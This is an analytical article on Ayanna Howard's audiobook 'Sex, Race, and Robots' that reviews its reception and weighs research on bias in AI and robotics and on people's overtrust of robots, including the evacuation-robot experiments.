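# Ayanna Howard's "Sex, Race, and Robots: How to Be Human in the Age of AI"

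## The book, its author and its reception

*Sex, Race, and Robots: How to Be Human in the Age of AI* is an audiobook by the American roboticist Ayanna Howard about prejudice in artificial intelligence. Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, released it on 24 September 2020 as an Audible Original, a title the company produces itself. The actor Amandla Stenberg reads it, and Audible gives the length as 6 hours and 15 minutes. Judging by Howard's interviews and Audible's description, she argues that AI systems and robots take on the prejudices of the people who make them, and that the public trusts these machines too readily. She presents the argument through the story of her own life as one of the few Black women in robotics.

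The book reflects the concerns of 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Audible's description mentions AI that monitored Black Lives Matter protests and governments that tracked COVID-19 patients by computer. The technologies that listeners recall from the book are mostly search engines, voice assistants, self-driving cars and social media feeds.

In a 2021 interview on *Data of Our Lives*, an episode of the engineering podcast Embedded, Howard called the audiobook the spoken form of a written book and guessed that the print edition was about a year and a half away. There is little sign that it was ever published, though it may exist. Goodreads lists the title as an audiobook, and in November 2026 Howard's website featured only a different book, *Rebooting the Machines*, which Broadleaf Books published in hardcover on 10 November.

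Howard's new book, *Rebooting the Machines*, covers some of the same topics as the audiobook. Its chapter titles include "Survey Says--The Sexiest Woman in the World Is a Robot" and "The System Is Perfect Until It Comes After You". But the publisher presents it as a new book and does not mention the audiobook, so readers can't assume that the two share a text. The publisher also says that Howard, long an optimist about AI, now thinks the scales are tipping toward dystopia.

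The 2020 book is a recording with no pages to look up, so public discussion of it relies on Howard's interviews, Audible's description and what listeners wrote afterwards. A few sentences of her text circulate because a podcast host read some aloud and a Goodreads reviewer copied out others.

### Howard's route to the subject

Howard began her career at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on technology for future Mars rovers. She then spent 16 years at Georgia Tech, where she founded a laboratory for machines that work alongside people and later chaired the School of Interactive Computing. Her field is human-robot interaction, which studies how people behave with robots. In November 2020, two months after the audiobook came out, Ohio State University named her its first female dean of engineering (The EDU Ledger, *Dr. Ayanna Howard*). Spelman College (2026), a historically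 Black college for women in Atlanta, appointed her its twelfth president from 1 August 2026. PBS News' *Exploring an AI reboot and the ethics that surround it* (2026) introduced her as Spelman's president in late November.

Howard's concern with bias came out of her own laboratory. She told Embedded that she had developed her robots' learning methods with children, and that the same methods worked less well with older adults. She also worked with autistic children, a group with more boys than girls, and noticed a slight difference when her robots interacted with girls. She gave no figures, so this account rests on her recollection. The experience helps explain her tone, because she had herself built machines that served some people better than others without wishing anyone harm. She began to ask what would happen once companies sold such systems to billions of people.

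In *Dr. Ayanna Howard wants you to ask the hard questions*, an Audible interview that accompanied the release, Howard gave two reasons for writing the book. She had watched laboratory technology move into society while the engineers behind it had no training in thinking about its effects, and she thought the public was simply accepting the technology that arrived.

### Why the book is also a memoir

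Howard hesitated before putting herself into the book. She had found much of the existing writing on AI, robotics and bias "removed", as she told Embedded, meaning detached from people's lives. She reasoned that listeners who recognised one of her stories would then take the surrounding technical material seriously. Audio served the same end, since she thought a voice would make the ideas more accessible and more human. She wrote for curious people without technical training, and included jokes and references for engineers. She pictured a new graduate who would have to live in the world that AI was making.

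Abby West, the editor who interviewed Howard for Audible, recalled a passage about Howard's first team meeting, where somebody dismissed her as a secretary who had wandered in. Whoever did this made a prediction from past cases. If most of the women at earlier engineering meetings had been secretaries, a new woman in the room was probably one too. A program that learns from old records can make the same mistake for the same reason, and the scene lets listeners who have never seen a data set feel what it is like to be misjudged this way.

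When West raised the scene, Howard talked about how to handle the anger. She said that emotions will come and there is nothing wrong with having them, but it is a mistake to let them take over. She gives nearly the same advice about technology. On Embedded, she complained that people deal with robots and search engines by reflex, jumping at the top result because it excites them, when they should pause and think. The story about the meeting therefore prepares a listener for her arguments about both trust and prejudice. But one meeting proves nothing about software, so the evidence for either argument has to come from elsewhere.

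Howard uses the word "anomaly" to connect her memoir to readers whose lives are nothing like hers. A Goodreads reviewer noted in November 2020 that she applies the word to herself, and Elecia White, who co-hosts Embedded, ended her episode by reading a line from the book that extends it to everyone, "We've all become anomalies in the world of AI". In statistics, an anomaly is a data point unlike the rest, and a system built on typical examples tends to handle such cases worst. Howard told White that everyone differs from the majority in something, if only in liking mayonnaise on fries, so bias is "guaranteed" to reach everyone at some point.

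That argument is persuasive, but it is weaker as proof. Going without mayonnaise is a much smaller harm than being wrongly identified by a police system, and someone who belongs to the majority in most respects may only ever experience the smaller kind. White gave Howard a better example by bringing up age, since most people will live long enough to face age bias.

### Three claims and their vocabulary

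Howard makes three main claims. The first is that machines inherit their creators' prejudices. According to Audible's description, a profession with few women and few Black people produces machines that "too often think like their flawed creators". The second is that people trust machines too much because, as Howard told Embedded, agreeing with a system that is usually right takes less mental energy than checking it. The third is that both problems depend on who builds the technology and whether everyone else questions it. When White asked what listeners should take away, Howard answered that everybody has some responsibility, including "a person that lives in a house somewhere in the middle of the Sahara".

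*Bias* in an AI system is a systematic difference in how well or how favourably it treats different groups of people. A speech recogniser is biased if it mishears women more often than men, but not if it mishears everyone equally often. *Training data* are the examples from which an AI system learns, such as labelled photographs of faces or a company's files on past job applicants. *Overtrust* means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, so an observer can't identify it without knowing how often the machine is right.

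Howard uses the word "bias" more loosely than this. On Embedded she applied it to people's prejudices ("we all have biases"), to skewed results from software and even to a music app's guesses about taste. This is natural in conversation, but it can make the claim that systems inherit human bias look true by definition, when evidence is needed to show that human prejudice causes system bias. Her own robots may have served older adults worse for a different reason, simply because they had learned among children.

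The book connects the claims through the way people treat machines socially. TWIML AI's *How to Be Human in the Age of AI with Ayanna Howard* (2021), a podcast episode about the book, presents it as an extension of Howard's research on relationships between humans and robots. One theme of the episode is *gendering a robot*, which means giving a machine a name, voice or shape that leads people to treat it as male or female. Gendering bears on both prejudice and trust, since designers can build their assumptions about women or men into the machine, and users' assumptions can then govern how they respond to it.

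### How listeners received it

Evidence of the book's reception comes more from listeners than from professional critics. The *Library Journal* praise that Howard's publisher quotes is for another of her books, *Rebooting the Machines*.

On Goodreads, 244 people have rated the audiobook, giving it an average of 4.02 out of five. From five stars down, the counts are 81, 97, 58, 6 and 2, so nearly three in four ratings are four stars or higher. The reception was warm, but the number of raters is small and they had chosen to listen to a six-hour audiobook on the subject.

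Some of the favorable reviews came from a promotional tour. Audiobookworm Promotions gave reviewers free copies, and one recipient wrote that Howard was sponsoring the tour. Among the thirty reviews that Goodreads displays first, two disclose that the reviewer received a free copy this way. Both give five stars, and both reviewers say the gift did not affect their opinion. One of these reviews, from the blog Westveil Books, also appears on Audible, so the reviews on the two sites are not wholly independent. The two ratings have only a slight effect on the average, which would be 4.01 without them. The tour could explain the book's good standing only if many more raters had received free copies without disclosing it.

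Listeners most liked how easy the book was to follow. One who had feared the technical parts reported that "even a noob like me" could understand them. Several others new to AI wrote much the same, and one wished she had studied AI ethics at school. People who already knew the subject were generally less enthusiastic. One found that Howard moved slowly through familiar material and hurried past the new ideas, and another had hoped for more depth on bias. Exceptions included a reviewer who ranked it among her favourite books on bias in AI.

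Stenberg's narration won praise on both sites. The Westveil reviewer thought it was perfect and noted that she had no trouble with the technical terms. Howard was delighted with the casting. She knew Stenberg from *The Hunger Games* and *The Hate U Give*, and saw her own mix of science fiction and social concern in those two films. One listener, who otherwise praised the narration, kept picturing the author in her early twenties. Another sometimes found the voice and tone hard to follow.

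The most common complaint, made by five of the thirty reviewers on Goodreads, is that the book is repetitive, meandering or in need of editing. One wrote that the chapters on the power of introverts and on mansplaining seemed to belong in a different book. Another said the six-hour recording felt unusually long and veered too far into autobiography.

Howard's use of memoir therefore had mixed results. It worked best for listeners who had lived something similar. A Black woman who had worked in robotics research wrote that much of the story resonated, and that Howard had made her see for the first time how much room for bias there is in qualifying exams, the tests that doctoral students must pass to continue. The Westveil reviewer responded by describing the two engineering degrees she had abandoned. White, who describes herself as white and comfortably off, connected with the book through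 memories of a California childhood and the early internet, and said that listening felt like hearing from a friend. Others found that the personal material distracted from the ideas it was meant to convey.

In one anecdote, a child pokes Howard's expensive robot and she tells him that robots will come to his house for revenge. The story disturbed a reviewer, who saw in it the kind of human failing that Howard asks people to examine in the book. It also fits poorly with the wish she expressed on Embedded that people would stop fearing AI as something beyond their control.

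The sharpest disagreement is about remedies. Several listeners thought Howard's advice impractical or too dependent on people being good, and two objected to its "solutionism", the assumption that most problems have a technical fix. A January 2025 reviewer went further, blaming institutions and ownership more than individual prejudice. He accuses Howard of shifting blame from the companies that profit from AI to the public that lives with it.

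## The claim that machines inherit prejudice about gender and race

On Embedded, Howard described a series of ordinary decisions, any of which can bias a system towards some people and against others. White recalled the same argument from the book. Howard doesn't accuse engineers of writing their prejudices into code on purpose.

### How bias gets in

The first decision is what data to collect. A face recogniser trained on few dark faces has little chance to learn to recognise them. People then label the data, and someone who marks photographs as happy or sad relies on a personal reading of faces. Developers set the program's parameters, the adjustable values that govern how it works, and choose the outcome it should predict. In lending, that could be the interest rate or the size of the loan, and the choice affects who benefits from the system. White added testing to the list, and Howard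 agreed. If White tests a pulse reader only on herself and four colleagues who look like her, she won't find out that it fails on anyone else.

Howard recalled that seven to ten years earlier, everyone in her field had been asking for more data. She still wants data that represent more people, but she thinks this remedy gets so much attention partly because it is one of the easier ones. More data can't fix a system that is trained to predict a badly chosen outcome. White brought up a résumé reader that rejected women because the company had never hired them. Another ten years of that company's files would only strengthen the pattern, so the developer has to stop treating past hiring as the measure of a good applicant.

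Some of Howard's examples involve no training data. She told Embedded a story she had heard about older cameras, whose makers had chosen a range of colours that made dark-skinned people look alike. By her account, they fixed this only when chocolate and furniture companies complained that their browns looked wrong. In *AI on the Bias*, an episode of the Georgia Tech library radio show Lost in the Stacks, she recalled looking into the astronaut programme. She is five feet tall, and NASA had tested its suits on taller people, which was enough to exclude her even if nobody disliked short people.

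A system's results can also shape what people believe. Howard asked the show's hosts to imagine a library catalogue that lists male scientists first. Most people look at the first few entries, so they would come away with a narrower idea of who does science. The TWIML AI summary of the book's themes calls search engines a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If a search engine also ranks pages by clicks, a small initial bias can grow.

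An invented example shows how such a bias can go unnoticed in testing. Suppose a developer tests a face recogniser on 1,000 people. It gets 2% of the 900 people in the majority wrong (18 people) and 20% of the other 100 (20 people). With 38 errors in total, the developer can truthfully report 96.2% accuracy. Yet the recogniser is ten times as likely to be wrong about someone in the smaller group, which accounts for more than half of the errors. If the developer then halves the majority's error rate and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 97.1%, but the gap grows from tenfold to twentyfold. The developer would find this gap only by counting errors separately for each group.

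### Job titles and voices

According to Jenna's (2020) Westveil Books review, *Sex, Race & Robots*, one of Howard's examples is AI systems that learned from the records of a patriarchal society to associate each profession with a gender, which becomes a problem when employers use them to filter applicants.

The best-known study of this, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), appeared four years before the book. It examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The embeddings were built from Google News articles, and arithmetic on the lists completed the analogy in the paper's title. That association came from the articles, so the programmers who built the embeddings didn't need to believe it themselves.

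Newer language models don't simply repeat the pattern. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored female candidates higher, and Black male candidates lower, than others with similar qualifications. They estimate that this could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. These results still show bias, but favouring women runs against the old stereotype, so "inherit" is too simple a word. Companies adjust their models after the initial training, which may have changed the direction of the bias, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

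Jenna reports Howard's claim that speech recognition software responds best to male voices in predominantly white dialects, because people with such voices design and test it. Audible's description goes further and mentions systems that "can't hear female voices". Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from five large companies. On average, the systems got about 35 words in 100 wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers, but they transcribed women more accurately than men in both groups. In those systems, the claim about race held up well, but not the claim about women. Speech recognition has changed too much since then for these figures to apply to a phone bought today.

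### Pedestrians and self-driving cars

According to Jenna, the book says that the sensors on self-driving cars register darker skin less well because they rely on reflected light, and that they miss children because companies usually test during school hours. The evidence has supported one of these claims more than the other.

The skin-tone claim comes from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), a study from Howard's university. The researchers used photographs of American streets and had people sort the pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to predict sunburn. They then tested programs that find people in an image and draw a box around each one.

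The result depended heavily on how precisely the program had to draw the box around each pedestrian. Wilson and colleagues scored each program on average precision, which combines how many pedestrians it finds with how many of its detections are right. When a detection counted only if the program's box closely matched the true one, eight models averaged 67.1% for light-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for dark-skinned ones. Under a looser standard, which requires the boxes to overlap by half, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The programs were finding dark-skinned people almost as often but outlining them less exactly. This could matter to a car that has to judge distance, but it is a very different problem from failing to detect someone.

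The test set was also small, with 387 light-skinned pedestrians and 100 dark-skinned ones. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their score for the darker group could be off by 17 percentage points, and that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned pedestrians. They were somewhat reassured that the gap appeared across models, but they tested all the models on the same 100 dark-skinned pedestrians, so the repeated result is weaker support than it seems.

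Part of the study bears on Howard's point about data. The training images held about 3.5 times as many light-skinned pedestrians as dark-skinned ones, and standard training gives each example equal weight, so the larger group has more influence on the result. Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of each dark-skinned pedestrian without adding any images. On the strict measure, the score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for dark-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for light-skinned people, so the choice to weight examples equally had lowered accuracy for both groups. The gap barely narrowed, but the new score for dark-skinned pedestrians was close to the original score for light-skinned ones.

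Later work has not confirmed a general skin-tone gap. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on four collections of street images. The first version, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that detectors did about 7.5 points worse on dark-skinned people. In the revised version of 2024, the detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of dark-skinned ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Li and colleagues used the looser standard for the boxes, under which the 2019 study had also found almost no gap, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

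This doesn't prove that the programs treat every skin tone alike. *TrustSkin* (2025), a paper on reading emotion from faces, criticises the Fitzpatrick scale as skewed towards lighter skin and unsuitable for this kind of testing. Two broad categories can also hide differences within each. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), a study of medical images, the accuracy gap for one model grew from 8.1 to 11.2 points when the researchers divided patients into six skin-tone groups instead of three. Some of that increase occurs because a broad group averages over its parts, but the same averaging could be hiding differences in the street images.

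The finding about children is much stronger. Brandão's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 leading methods it examined missed children more often than adults. Li and colleagues found the same in all eight newer detectors they tested, which missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. At night, these detectors also missed women more often than men, by 3.4 percentage points, but they did not do so by day.

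Howard's explanation about school hours may be partly right. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled were children, so children are scarce in street photographs. But the researchers point to a simpler cause, that children are small and small figures are harder to detect. If that is the cause, children would be in danger even if nobody who built the car were prejudiced against them.

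Some newer experimental cars leave driving decisions to a language model trained on human writing, which raises a question closer to Howard's. Human drivers show racial and gender bias in which pedestrians they stop for. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (September 2026) sets out a test for the same bias in these models and reports that they can inherit it. If a car detects two people equally well but stops for only one, that is much closer to prejudice than failing to detect a small figure.

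### The case against gendering robots

Howard also objects to the way designers give machines a gender. In *Sex, Race, and Robots author Ayanna Howard discusses how to identify, fight bias* (Demaitre, 2020), she said that most voice assistants came with a female voice by default. She explained that about 95% of administrative assistants are women, so customers expect a woman and find a male voice jarring. She worried that people who grow used to ordering around a female voice that never answers back will expect the same from women. She advised switching Siri to a male voice.

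She had a similar complaint about Pepper, a humanoid service robot from the Japanese company SoftBank. "Why is Pepper curvy?" she asked, and argued that a shape meant to look unthreatening can easily end up looking subservient. SoftBank describes Pepper as gender neutral. According to an essay from Silicon Valley Robotics, Americans tend to see a female helper, while people in Asia are more likely to see a boy, perhaps because they grew up with the cartoon robot Astro Boy. This is one observer's impression, but if it is right, designers only partly control which gender people see in a robot.

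In the 2020 study *Why Should We Gender?*, Howard, De'Aira Bryant and Jason Borenstein tested one common reason for gendering robots. They expected people to trust a robot more when its gender matched the stereotype for its job, for example, to trust a female robot nurse more than a male one. They asked people about male and female robots in a range of occupations, only some of which already used robots.

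The robot's gender made no significant difference to trust. Whether people thought a robot could do the job predicted trust better than either the robot's gender or the participant's. Howard said in Science Friday's *For These Robots, Sexism Isn't The Problem* (2020) that people mostly thought it couldn't. They doubted robots even in surgery and security, where companies were already selling them. Delivery was an exception, although delivery robots were still rare. Howard blamed the news for these views, because people had seen security robots falling into pools and heard that delivery drones would arrive soon.

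The result is in tension with her claim that people trust machines too much, and with an earlier experiment in which people followed a robot during a staged evacuation. People may say they distrust robots in general and still obey the one in front of them. It is also unsurprising that trust in a worker follows belief in the worker's competence, since the two are nearly the same judgement.

Howard still opposes gendering machines, and she has a reason from the study: if a female voice doesn't increase people's trust in a robot nurse, the designer gains little by repeating a stereotype. She doesn't think making every assistant male would solve the problem, because the developer would still be imposing a choice between two genders and leaving out people who fit neither. She would let users decide. If two people then discover that one calls the surgical robot "he" and the other "she", they might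 ask themselves why.

That argument is reasonable, but it goes beyond what the experiment tested. The study measured trust, while Howard's main fear is that the habits people learn with machines will spread to how they treat women. A robot's gender could have a large effect on how politely people treat it even if it has no effect on how much they trust it. Leaving the choice to users also has a drawback she doesn't address, since many may choose the stereotype.

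### Whether people treat dark robots differently

Howard takes the same view of race, a subject on which her group entered a dispute with other researchers. In *Robots and racism* (2018), Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues adapted a test that psychologists introduced in 2002. Players see pictures of men holding either a gun or a harmless object and must quickly decide whether to shoot. In the original, players were faster to shoot armed Black men and faster to spare unarmed white men, a pattern that psychologists call shooter bias. Bartneck and colleagues added pictures of a small humanoid robot recoloured with human skin tones, and reported the same bias against the dark robot.

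Howard questioned both the ethics and the method of the experiment. The participants had answered questions about Black and white Americans before they played. She suspected that these questions had led them to see the robots in racial terms, an effect called priming.

Her group responded with a pilot study, *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?* (Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard, 2018). They showed 198 people videos of a small robot acting happy or angry and asked them to name the emotion, but asked nothing about racial attitudes. Ninety-eight people saw a white robot and 100 saw a black one. Participants recognised happiness about half the time with either robot. They recognised anger 64.3% of the time with the black robot and 58.7% with the white one, and the researchers found no significant difference in their overall results. Howard told Science Friday that people saw the robots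 simply as robots "as long as you didn't label them".

The pilot is too small to support that. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that the true rate of recognising anger could be anywhere from about 4 points lower for the black robot to 15 points higher. The data are therefore consistent both with no bias and with a sizeable tendency to see anger in a black robot, the stereotype the group wanted to test. Reliably detecting a difference of the size they observed would take about 1,200 judgements of each robot, and they had about 200. The pilot also had no primed group for comparison, and judging a robot's mood is a different task from deciding quickly whether to shoot it.

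Bartneck's group then addressed the objection more directly in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White* (Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2019), which removed the human pictures and left all questions about race until after the game. The bias remained. The 106 participants took 5 to 8 milliseconds longer to hold fire on an unarmed dark robot than on an unarmed light one, though they shot armed robots of both colours equally fast and made no more mistakes with one colour than the other. The study could detect so small an effect with 106 people because each judged both colours many times, whereas each of Howard's participants saw only one robot.

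In a second experiment with 312 people, Addison and colleagues added brown robots, and the overall bias was no longer significant. They suggest that more variety among robots might reduce prejudice. That is possible, but the result came close to the usual threshold for significance, and people were still slower to spare the dark version of one of the three robot models. *Do robots have race?*, a later paper from the same circle of researchers, describes the original finding more carefully, as people being willing to assign races to robots "when asked".

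In *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, a later and larger study, He, Zhang and Barfield (2025) examined a more practical decision. They asked 421 Americans, in nearly equal numbers of Black, Latino, white and Asian participants, to choose robots for a building site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field. The scenes contained no people and the descriptions didn't mention race. Participants still favoured lighter robots for the hospital and for tutoring, and accepted darker ones more readily for construction and sport. In a second experiment, 617 other people first saw human workers in each setting, and their choices shifted in line with the stereotypes.

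This counts against Howard's belief that the bias goes away when researchers stop mentioning race. It also gives her some practical support. The six options that He and colleagues used included a silver robot and a teal one, and both were popular in every setting, so a company that wants people to accept its robots has little need to give them a human skin colour.

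## The claim that people trust machines too much

Howard argues that people stop checking a machine that is usually right because this saves effort, which she called "energy conservation" on Embedded. She said they stop very quickly with AI and robots because they already assume that such machines know what they are doing, and that the habit is hard to break. She also thinks people will trust a robot whether or not it is biased. If so, overtrust makes bias worse, since someone who has stopped checking is unlikely to notice that a system treats some people unfairly.

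### How a good record lulls people

An experiment by Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, fits Howard's account well. They asked 110 people to imagine spending four weeks on safari while a robot at home fed their beloved cat. Each day, participants could either go on safari, where they could not phone, or make a boring drive to a village to check on the cat and call for help if necessary. The robot worked well at first, and participants checked less and less. In the fourth week it failed three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner had chosen the safari on those days. Participants relied mostly on their own experience, and a demonstration of the robot's skills and other people's reports about it had little lasting effect.

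Checking less often after weeks of success is reasonable, but three weeks is a short record. A robot that fails at random on one day in ten has about an 11% chance of getting through 21 days without a fault. Its owner would then see the same perfect record as the owner of a much better robot. The cat was imaginary, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would neglect a real one.

Ullrich and colleagues see the same pattern in drivers who slept or played games while Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was steering. But one of their examples points to a different cause. After a crash in China, the driver said Tesla's promotion had led him to believe he was buying a self-driving car. Other customers there said salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do. These buyers were misled before they had any experience with the system that could make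 them complacent, so the seller bears much of the blame for their overtrust.

### The evacuation experiment

The best-known evidence for Howard's claim is an experiment she ran with Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and two other colleagues, published as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Robinette had expected people to trust the robot too little. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and didn't tell them the study's real purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Each volunteer followed it to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article.

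The main experiment had 26 participants. For 13 of them, the robot went directly to the conference room. For the other 13, it took a roundabout route, with errors such as entering the wrong room or circling before it found the right one. While each participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door to find the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing with its arms. It directed people to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

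All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), drawing on a *New Scientist* report, gives the starting number as 30. Two of them never left the room, and the researchers removed two others. If the two who stayed count as not following, 26 out of 28 people, or 93%, followed the robot.

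The team then tried three more kinds of failure on small groups. In the "broken robot" trial, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list five people in an "immobilized robot" trial and six in an "incorrect guidance" trial, where the robot pointed to a dark room. That leaves five of the 42 volunteers for the broken-robot trial, if the four people missing from the main result were not among the 42. They probably weren't, because counting them would leave only one person for that trial, and Georgia Tech reported several.

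In the dark-room trial, most of the six participants didn't go back out the way they had come in, which was safe. Some headed for the dark room even though furniture blocked it. Across all the trials, 95% of participants (40 of 42) either followed the robot or stayed beside it. But those who stayed beside a robot pointing at a dark room may have been confused, so staying shouldn't count as trust without further evidence.

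### Did they really trust it?

All 13 people followed a robot that had made mistakes. With so few people, the true rate could be as low as about 75%, but that would still be high. It is harder to know why they followed the robot.

According to Wagner's slides, participants rated the emergency low for realism but reported more confusion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations that the researchers themselves considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger. They may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the study required it, and students may trust technology more than other people do. Someone who follows a robot to finish a study isn't relying on it for safety. The researchers also suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the alarm, which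 would be closer to trust.

Following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake in the main experiment either. There was smoke in the hallway participants had come through, and an emergency robot could plausibly have information about which exits were clear. The robot did point them to a real exit. In real fires, people often ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, a habit that guide robots could help correct. Few participants noticed the exit sign, so most can't have weighed it against the robot's advice. The dark room is a better test of overtrust because the robot's advice was plainly bad, but only six people took part.

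Earlier simulations had given a very different result. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard had 15 male students escape from a virtual shopping mall several times. Only five followed the robot every time it appeared, and four participants said they lost trust in it when it passed a clearly marked exit.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, looked more closely at what happens after a robot makes a mistake. They recruited people online to find their way out of a virtual building twice and offered them a robot guide each time. In the emergency version, participants had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". Of the 60 people whose robot first took a roundabout route or stopped short of the exit, 29 refused its help the second time, compared with only one of the 30 whose robot had done well.

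About half of the online participants gave up on a robot after it failed, while none of the 13 participants in a real building did. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger may make people more eager to hand responsibility to a robot. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The online participants chose calmly, before each round began, and had read that about half of people survived without a robot. Their robot had failed at the same job they needed it to do next. The robot in the building had made its mistakes while looking for a conference room, then reappeared as an emergency guide, so people may have thought it was bad at the first job but good at the second. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

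The evacuation result also doesn't fit Howard's main explanation, that trust builds as a machine keeps working. Nobody in the building had spent weeks watching the robot succeed, and half had just watched it fail. Her remark that people already assume machines know what they are doing explains the result better. The two causes may need different remedies. A driver who has grown complacent needs a reason to start checking again, while a person who overestimates a robot's abilities needs to learn its limits.

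### Later experiments

Wagner's group has since repeated the basic finding with more people. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), the researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, who were tested alone or in groups, followed it. This is good evidence that people will follow a robot when an alarm goes off. It is weaker evidence on whether they will overlook its mistakes, since the researchers compared individuals with groups and one robot design with another.

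*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) uses video of 14 people in staged evacuations to build models that predict where evacuees will go. Such models could help designers test robots without staging more evacuations, but they will only be as realistic as the behaviour they learn from. Wagner himself warned in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to a real emergency.

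His review also mentions a contrary result. When Boukas and colleagues had a robot guide people during a simulated evacuation, it got only about 12% of them to follow. Wagner knew of no other group that had tested a physical robot in an evacuation experiment, so the only independent test he could cite found far less compliance than his own team had. The robot's design, the crowd or the building could explain the difference. But if a robot gives good directions and only 12% of people follow it, people trust it too little.

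A security experiment described in Wagner's slides gives Howard stronger independent support. Booth and colleagues had a robot ask students to let it through a secure dormitory door. The students had recently been warned about security. They didn't know they were in an experiment, so they weren't just being cooperative participants. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80% opened the door. In later interviews, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

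### People who say they distrust robots

In 2020, Howard argued both that people trust robots too much and that they don't trust them. Robohub's *HRI 2020 Keynote* announces her talk on overtrust, including studies of children with disabilities. That year she also published *Why Should We Gender?*, in which most participants doubted that robots could do the jobs she asked about.

One possible explanation is that people say one thing and do another. Robinette and colleagues found some evidence of this in a version of their simulation where participants played for a $1 bonus instead of survival. Of the 60 people whose robot had failed, 42 used it again, but 20 of those 42 didn't say they trusted it. Twelve of the 20 said they used it out of curiosity. So when little is at stake, using a machine is weak evidence of trusting it.

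That can't be the whole explanation. In the survival version, people's reported trust closely matched their choices, and participants in the smoke experiment said they had trusted the robot. People don't always express distrust in surveys either. When Howard, Wagner and Jason Borenstein surveyed parents of children with movement disorders (average age nine) about robotic exoskeletons, 55% expected their child to climb, jump or run in one.

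The more likely explanation is that the studies examined different things. *Why Should We Gender?* asked about robots in general doing whole jobs, such as nursing or surgery. The evacuees met one particular robot, labelled for the task, and had to decide quickly. To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask people about robots in general and then put the same people through the evacuation experiment. For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Howard's, that people often obey a machine that is in front of them and seems made for the job.

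### Warnings and refusals

Howard's first remedy is for machines to disclose how often they make mistakes. Developers usually know roughly how accurate a robot is before they release it, she told Science Friday, so the robot should explain this to its users in a way they can understand. Users could then decide for themselves whether to follow the robot. She expected this to increase trust, but it could also reduce overtrust, since accurate disclosure should lower people's trust in unreliable machines.

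A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate and people can compare it with their other options. If a robot rates exits as 80% likely to be safe, about 80% of them should be safe. Even with an accurate figure, a person who can see another exit that is 95% likely to be safe should ignore the robot, while someone lost in smoke should probably follow it. Elecia White told Howard that she would want such a number but suspected that most people wouldn't.

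The evacuation experiment gives another reason for doubt, because some participants followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it was broken. Only errors during the emergency made people question the robot. The warning may have come too early. In simulations that Wagner describes, a robot that had made a mistake apologized or promised to do better. About 23% of people trusted it when the message came early, and about 70% when it came close to the moment of decision. A warning might also work best at that moment, although these experiments did not test that.

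A designer could easily misuse this remedy, because the apology raised people's trust without making the robot any better at finding exits. A company could give its product a modest, honest-sounding manner and end up with customers who trust it more than they should.

Howard's second, stricter remedy is a "denial of service", which she described on Embedded. A car that detects its driver has relied on it too much turns off self-driving for the next trip. Christopher White, the show's other host, pointed out that Tesla was already doing something similar by removing inattentive drivers from a test of its self-driving software. He thought it would make people very angry. Howard agreed that people would lose some sense of control, and she wasn't confident the lesson would last. A driver might pay attention after the first denial but lose self-driving again a week later.

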